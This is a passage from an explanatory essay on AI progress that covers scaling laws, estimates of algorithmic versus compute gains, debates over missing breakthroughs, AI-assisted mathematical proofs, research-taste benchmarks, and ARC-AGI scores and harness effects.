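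A law with no known mechanism can also fail without warning, as the first influential scaling law for language models did. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the field moved in that direction. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG were all trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues then showed that such models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They attributed the error partly to Kaplan's training schedule, which made models look worse than they were after short training. The curve fitted Kaplan's data well, and no one could have told from it that the data depended on the schedule.

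A scaling law describes what happens when developers scale up an existing method, so it cannot forecast the effect of switching to a new one. For example, no curve fitted to earlier networks could have predicted the transformer.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Several researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from fields including chess, Go, factoring and logic puzzles, and estimated the algorithms' share by subtracting what faster hardware should have contributed. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Chess programs, for instance, gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of them from hardware.

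Grace warns that such figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to study and report problems where progress has been fast. Programs for the SAT logic problem improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions, but their improvement looked much faster in surveys whose authors chose the problems afterwards. The records also predate language models, and those for machine learning did not allow the same division.

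For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. By extrapolation, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in predictions to the growth in compute and the rest to better algorithms.

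The 95% range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the gain over nine years could be anywhere from about 190-fold to 17-million-fold. Later models were usually larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of newer algorithms. The method also counts better training text as a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two actual models. They assumed that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

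Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers with and without recent improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half. Together, the tested improvements, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as compute-efficient as with an LSTM, the main design for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for the changes they did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100 times, far below 22,000.

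Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Suppose that design X halves its removable loss with every hundredfold increase in compute, that design Y halves it with every tenfold increase, and that both start with the same loss at the same compute. If Y's compute grows 10 times, X's must grow 100 times to match it, so Y is 10 times as efficient. If Y's compute grows 100 times, X's must grow 10,000 times, so Y is 100 times as efficient, even though its design hasn't changed.

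In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and moving from Kaplan's balance of model size and training text to Chinchilla's reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain from algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

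The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations. The figures for 2023 are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22, over 100,000 times more. A small error in either slope would greatly change those figures, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But earlier work on speech had also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

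If the direction is right, "the rate of algorithmic progress" has no single value. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but relative to a slightly simpler transformer it stays at about double. Dividing credit between algorithms and compute is equally hard, because each contributes much less without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same objection to models that multiply algorithms by compute, and describes an extreme alternative in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute to use it.

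This also affects the finding most favourable to scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier, while shared improvements in algorithms were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But across all 809 models, compute explained just 32% of the differences in score. Their method attributes gains entirely to compute even when they depend on a design suited to large scale. Since nearly all these models are transformers, the study shows how much compute helps once developers have the transformer, but cannot show how much it would have helped without it.

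Much of what such studies call algorithmic progress may also be better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly design and yearly text collection from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newest design as much as using 3.7 times. Careful filtering of text probably matters more for small models, which have less room for useless material, so the ratio may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han also doubt that the designs' main contribution was saving compute. Many of the designs kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which made it possible to use more compute.

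*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a 2019 change to attention. The original transformer could in principle read texts of any length, but beyond a fairly short length its memory use left the processors almost idle. The 2019 change made longer texts practical but lowered quality somewhat, and later changes recovered most of that loss. It would count as a step backwards on a measure of how much compute models need to reach an earlier level of performance on short texts.

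These estimates also miss most of the effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for them. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the training compute, though it made answers more expensive. This gain, which came from changing the tasks models train on and how long they reason, is larger than the one Mertens and colleagues found for all shared improvements over two years.

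## The conceptual breakthroughs said to be missing

Reasoning models came from a new way of training an existing kind of network. Many researchers think that AGI will take at least one more conceptual breakthrough, a new idea about how to build intelligence rather than more compute, more data or better engineering. Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

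Some of these people have started companies based on their views. LeCun's AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, have each raised over $1 billion. The money shows they are serious, but it also gives them a reason to say that something is missing. Companies that rely on scaling have the opposite incentive, yet OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

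The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran the survey that sceptics cite most, questioning its own community for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

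AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The result is good evidence that academic researchers doubted scaling at that time, but it doesn't show what they thought scaling lacked. Five abilities are most often said to be missing.

### Continual learning and long-term memory

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system is put to use. A new employee keeps getting better at the job for months, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns later has to fit into its context window or into notes that it saves and rereads.

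Some lessons fit in a short note, such as "this client wants invoices on Fridays," but nobody could write down everything a radiologist learns from ten thousand scans.

Silver's company is trying to build systems that learn from experience, by trial and error, without imitating human data. Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, also favors this approach. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation cannot produce a continual learner. For example, to imitate what a physicist would write after a year in an unfamiliar field, a model would have to do something equivalent to that year's learning.

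A model with fixed weights could still keep learning in principle, because an agent with an external memory can run any program, including one that learns. The dispute is about whether training will produce a model that uses its memory well enough. Companies may also not have tried very hard, for commercial reasons. If a model kept learning inside each customer's business, the developer would have to maintain a separate version for every customer, and each version would lose what it had learned when the next model came out.

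Models have become better at learning within a single long task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave them AI research problems with up to 40 hours of processor time for experiments, spread over as much as five days. After 30 processor-hours, 21% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 were still improving their results, compared with 43% of runs by Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1. The older o1 often got stuck adjusting the settings of its first working solution. This learning happens without any change to the weights, but five days is much shorter than the months over which an employee improves.

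### Learning from few examples

People also need much less experience than machines to learn many skills. A learner driver in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The model that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

That comparison overstates the learner's advantage, because the learner has already practiced seeing and moving for some sixteen years, and many of Waymo's miles came after its model could already drive. But the gap is also large for language. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, nearly 5,000 times as many.

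LeCun thinks a different architecture would learn from less data. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggests in Transformer's article that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. In that case, their advantage is mostly inductive bias that evolution supplied, and it would not help a machine predict how a protein folds.

Language models can already learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Training on trillions of words may therefore be more like evolution than one person's education. But training is a poor substitute for evolution if models can learn only tasks similar to those they were trained on. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be unfamiliar for this reason.

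### Models of the physical world

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including how the agent's own actions will change it. People use one when they reach for a cup. LeCun argues that predicting raw data is a bad way to acquire such a model, because most of the detail doesn't matter. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the movement of every leaf beside a road, though a driver only needs to know where the cars are going.

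His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts the next description instead of the next image. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

Other companies generate the images directly. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into an interactive scene, but an AI agent can do little more than walk and jump in it, and only for a few minutes. The start-up World Labs says such systems, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

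It is less clear whether a language model also acquires a world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model still developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later experiment, transformers trained on driving directions in New York City predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the street map implied by their internal activity was full of impossible routes. So good predictions don't require an accurate world model, at least when no roads are closed.

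Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, a company that builds world models, compares today's versions to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its successor, GPT-3, was over a hundred times larger and far more capable. If his comparison is right, world models mainly lack data and compute. The data are hard to get, so some start-ups pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry.

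### Causal reasoning

Causal reasoning is working out what would happen if somebody intervened, rather than noticing what usually occurs together. Suppose there are storms on 10% of days, and a barometer reads low before 80% of storms but on only 5% of other days. The probability of a storm after a low reading is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the probability of a storm is still 10%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes these probabilities as P(storm | low) and P(storm | do(low)). No amount of data on the first can determine the second without some assumption about what causes what.

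Advocates of world models suspect that language models fail at long tasks because they understand cause and effect poorly. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI similarly argues that a system that only watches or reads typically learns correlations, while a robot can test causes by acting. But it adds that a body is not strictly necessary for this. Text contains the results of many other people's experiments, and a model with access to a computer can run its own.

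Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models could predict the results of such experiments. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs and gave each model the problem, a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. Guessing that the score would not change gives an error of 0.608 on their scale. Because of random variation, even a perfect forecaster could not get below about 0.211. The best models have closed half of the gap between these two errors. If the current trend continues, models would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

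Each experiment is an intervention, so this tests causal prediction, although in a field covered heavily in the models' training data. The models' experimental practice was weaker. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

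### Original ideas

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a very dense net. More data and parameters make the holes smaller, but "it's still a net". He argues that a trained model can only recombine what it has stored, because its weights and architecture are fixed. He thinks that people keep revising a graph of concepts and that this is how they came up with ideas such as number and entropy.

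Cao's remedy is to combine language models with symbolic procedures, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long advocated. In AAAI's survey, 62% of the researchers who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

The argument fails as a claim about what is possible, because new ideas can be combinations of familiar parts. The supposed proof that no algorithm is creative fails for the same reason. Language models may still be bad at finding the valuable combinations.

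Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, cites its system's design for a strong, light and flexible sheet, based on the scales of a butterfly's wing, as evidence. But the journalist who wrote Transformer's article and her editor each gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got something similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. Originality is easier to judge on a problem that many able people have tried and failed to solve.

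### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that ζ(*s*) = 0 only if *s* is a negative even number or has a real part of 1/2.

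This matters because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million, and similar limits apply however far one counts.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had certified it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

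*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His example of Claude's contribution starts from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The method differentiates a polynomial to count how many times it has the same zero. Whole numbers can't be differentiated this way, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, a known technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed applying them in a chain of √X steps for a sum over the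 numbers up to X, which would be a million steps if X were a trillion.

The work also drew on other recent results. In August, Anthropic had published a new theorem about the zeta function's zeros, which came out of a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one of the Claude agents involved, which another Claude had told to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In October, AI proved a statement about the same zeros that is weaker than the hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.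 What Happens Now?* (2026).

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The new proof seems to meet the second condition. It descends from Stepanov's argument, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

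People will find it hard to tell whether it also contains a new type of mathematics until they understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements but still did not prove them in ordinary mathematical terms. The original length is a poor measure of how many ideas there are, because a version that appeared five days later was only about 76,000 lines long.

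So the proof is strong evidence against the view that language models can only fill in routine steps. It is weaker evidence that they can work without people, since Alpöge spent months working with Claude and chose the direction at a critical point. Some of OpenAI's results suggest that less guidance can be enough. In October the company released hundreds of new mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. But people had supplied those problems too, and an idea for building AGI would not come as a precise statement that Lean could check.

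### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported on his blog. Both companies also provided versions in Lean. The statement is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

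determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

The determinant and the permanent of a table with *n* rows are each a sum of *n*! products, and they differ only in the signs. With 20 rows there are about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only about 2,700 multiplications, because the minus signs let most of the work cancel. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in *n*.

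Such a proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, which is why theorems of this kind have been so rare. Fortnow called this one "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". This is a second field in which AI has solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. But people had already posed the question exactly, as they had with the Riemann hypothesis, and it is unclear from the description "AI-written" how much of the strategy people suggested.

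### The case that no new paradigm is needed

Sceptics have often said that language models would never do something they soon did. In a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun said that no language model would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because he thought no text explains this. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. Forecasters who thought AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis expected a much longer wait. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035.

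This record is a reason to be cautious about declaring an ability out of reach, but it is a biased sample, because people rarely write about pessimistic predictions that still hold. The record also depends on what counts as a new paradigm. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was one, then those who said that predicting text would not be enough were partly right.

Scott Alexander, who writes about AI and forecasting, argues that AGI would not be far off even if it required a new paradigm. While scaling works, AI companies have little reason to search hard for an alternative. If it stopped working, they would all start searching at once, with far more researchers and computing power than the field has ever had.

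The recent past gives this some support. Of the twelve ideas behind today's language models in the historical table, six date from 2012 or later, or about one every two years. At that rate, Hassabis's one or two missing ideas would take two to five years. But the table lists only ideas that somebody found, and the remaining ones may be harder to find. Money does not reliably produce such ideas, since backpropagation arrived while the industry was investing in expert systems. Alexander's argument shows that needing a breakthrough does not mean AGI is decades away, but it can't show that the breakthrough would come soon.

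### Whether AI could find the missing ideas itself

The search could go faster still if AI systems did part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure one of the skills this requires, which they call experimental research taste. It is the ability to decide which experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from them.

The test has eight unpublished problems typical of AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes experiments but never writes code. A second AI, the same for every participant, carries out the experiments and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

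The main score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert reaches a result after 20 processor-hours and a model reaches it after 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

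A second score compares only the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time. It has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching good results, but the quality of those results has not jumped in the same way.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model search the literature and classify submissions by how new they were.

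| Class | Meaning | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one part | 8% |
| Invented | Includes a part that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the 540 classified model submissions was labelled Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Forty hours on one processor evidently favours skilfully combining existing ideas. The classification may also miss breakthroughs. The transformer might have counted as Modified, since attention was already three years old when the transformer's inventors built a whole network around it.

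A more serious limitation is that TasteVal gives every participant a problem and a way to score solutions, whereas someone looking for a missing idea about intelligence must first decide what the problem is and has no agreed scoring rule. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four of the problems with the scoring rule hidden. Both models' scores fell by half or slightly more, although with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

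Models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where chance would give 50% and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement with experts is an awkward measure of the ability to recognize breakthroughs, because most experts might reject a real one at first.

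For now, AI can probably speed up testing ideas more than choosing which ones to pursue. That could still help a great deal if the missing idea is a combination of known parts that nobody has had time to try.

### Telling a missing idea from missing engineering

One way to tell the two apart is to measure how quickly the gap closes as compute grows. Chinchilla was trained on nearly 5,000 times as many words as a person takes in. If each tenfold increase in training compute halved the number of words a model needs for the same ability, closing that gap would take about 12 such increases, or a trillion times the compute, which nobody could supply. The field would then need a new idea in practice, even if scaling would work in principle. If each tenfold increase instead cut the number of words by a factor of ten, fewer than four increases would be enough, and developers would get there in about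 five years at the recent pace of compute growth.

But curves fitted to such measurements can mislead, as Kaplan's did because of an unsuitable training schedule. Comparing two methods on the same data at several scales is safer, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer and the LSTM. The same kind of comparison could test LeCun's claim about world models. If he is right, systems that predict pixels should fall further behind JEPA as both get more video. More video alone should make the existing systems much better if Cameron is right that the field is at its GPT-2 stage.

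An employer could test continual learning by keeping one model in the same job for six months, with all its notes, and then comparing it with a fresh copy that receives only a written handover. If the experienced model does no better, its notes contain nothing useful that a handover could not. If it keeps improving as a person would, better memory software may be all that is missing.

Originality is the hardest to test, because an idea enters the training data once someone has had it. Hassabis has suggested training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be very hard to explain as recombination of stored answers. Failure would be ambiguous, because today's models need far more text than exists from before 1911, and the model might fail only because it learns too little from each word.

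## ARC-AGI and the measurement of learning on unfamiliar problems

Inventing new problems and keeping them secret is a cheaper way to keep answers out of a model's training data than training it only on old books. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, did this in 2019 with a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI. He wanted to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it can already do.

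### Why skill is not enough

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much it practiced, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, but one needs ten times as much practice. The system that needs less practice is more intelligent by this definition.

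A high score on a familiar task doesn't show this efficiency, because developers can raise the score with built-in knowledge or more training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

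Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, the formal version of this definition uses algorithmic information theory. But Chollet rejects their single absolute scale, and argues that for now we can meaningfully use only tasks that matter to people. He also wants test-takers to start out equal, so his test assumes only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the expectations that people seem to be born with about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The test contains no words, arrows or pictures of cats. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with built-in knowledge beyond Core Knowledge.

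### A puzzle from the first version

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few examples, usually three, of an input grid paired with an output grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Each grid has up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The test-taker then sees a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the right output.

One of the public training puzzles begins with this example, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

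```
input      output
......     ......
..G...     ..G...
.G.G..     .GYG..
..G.G.     ..GYG.
...G..     ...G..
......     ......
```

1. Compare the two grids. The green cells are the same, but two black cells have turned yellow.
2. Look for what those two cells have in common. Both have green on all four sides.
3. Check this against the other examples. Some of their yellow areas are several cells wide, so the rule must be that black areas turn yellow if green encloses them.
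4. Check the green lines that do not close up. There is no yellow beside them, which fits.
5. Apply the rule to the new input.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule, so memorising one is little help with the next. Most people can solve such puzzles, though not every one they try. In an independent study cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set.

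ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, and score 60% on average.

### A game from the third version

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, launched it on March 25, 2026. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win.

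ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82, which a player can work out as follows.

1. The screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small pattern. Trying the keys shows that one rotates the container and another applies paint.
2. A few more attempts show that the container's position decides which side gets the paint.
3. The pattern in the corner turns out to be a target to copy.
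4. The player can now plan which way to turn the container before each use of the paint.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did by its sixth step, but it never inferred that it should copy the target, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about falling sand. This kind of failure, in which a model identifies an effect but can't infer a rule of the game from it, was the most common one in 160 recorded attempts.

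### Scoring, and what "100% for humans" means

The score depends on how many actions a player takes the first time it sees a game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this formula for each completed level, with a small capped bonus for beating the human baseline:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the baseline number of actions and *a* is the number the AI took. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and five times as many earns 4%, at which point the test ends. Later levels count for more.

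Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model that finished every level with three times the baseline number of actions would score only 11%, so becoming three times as efficient would raise its score to 100%.

The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, who played in San Francisco and earned about $130 a session plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's action count.

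ARC Prize's announcement that "Humans score 100%" means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. All ten people who tested one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The baseline for the hardest levels therefore comes from the few people who finished them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

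### The scores from 2020 to 2026

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% or 87.5% | | |
| April 2025 | o3 (as released) | | 3% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
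| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first big jump came with o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by Chollet, reported that it scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, at $4,560 a puzzle. Paying a person to solve one would cost about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so it had seen the format before. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought o3 searched for a chain of thought to fit each puzzle, and that GPT-4 could not have done this with any amount of extra compute.

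OpenAI later released a different version of o3, which scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Models needed five years to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI, about 16 months to pass 90% on the second, and less than six months to pass 60% on the third.

The two scores for GPT-6 come from two ways of running its strongest version, Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the setup with the better memory took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In August 2025, ARC Prize saw "a clear divide" between people and AI on this measure and expected the divide to last even after AI could finish the games.

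This result is important by Chollet's definition, because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game the player needed. However, it does not measure how much a model reasons between actions, which is unlimited. At the setting used for the comparison, Astra cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried.

In November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Several other models still scored below 10%, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.4%.

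### How much the harness matters

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what information the model receives, what it retains and what actions it can take. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and carries a model's visible notes from one turn to the next but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own memory features, which keep the private reasoning and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

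In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played the ARC-AGI-3 games so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

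| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's score to the harness software. Her best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. She also notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

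She is right about that comparison, but the harness can't be the whole explanation. The score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September in the same standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar memory features, scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the secret ones. Good memory seems necessary for a near-perfect score, but it isn't enough for a weaker model to get one.

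A harness designed for particular games can raise a model's score much more. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

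The Provider Adapter probably gives a fairer comparison with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with each other, and it also tests whether a model can keep adequate notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and now publishes scores from both setups.

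### Learning to learn, or training on similar games

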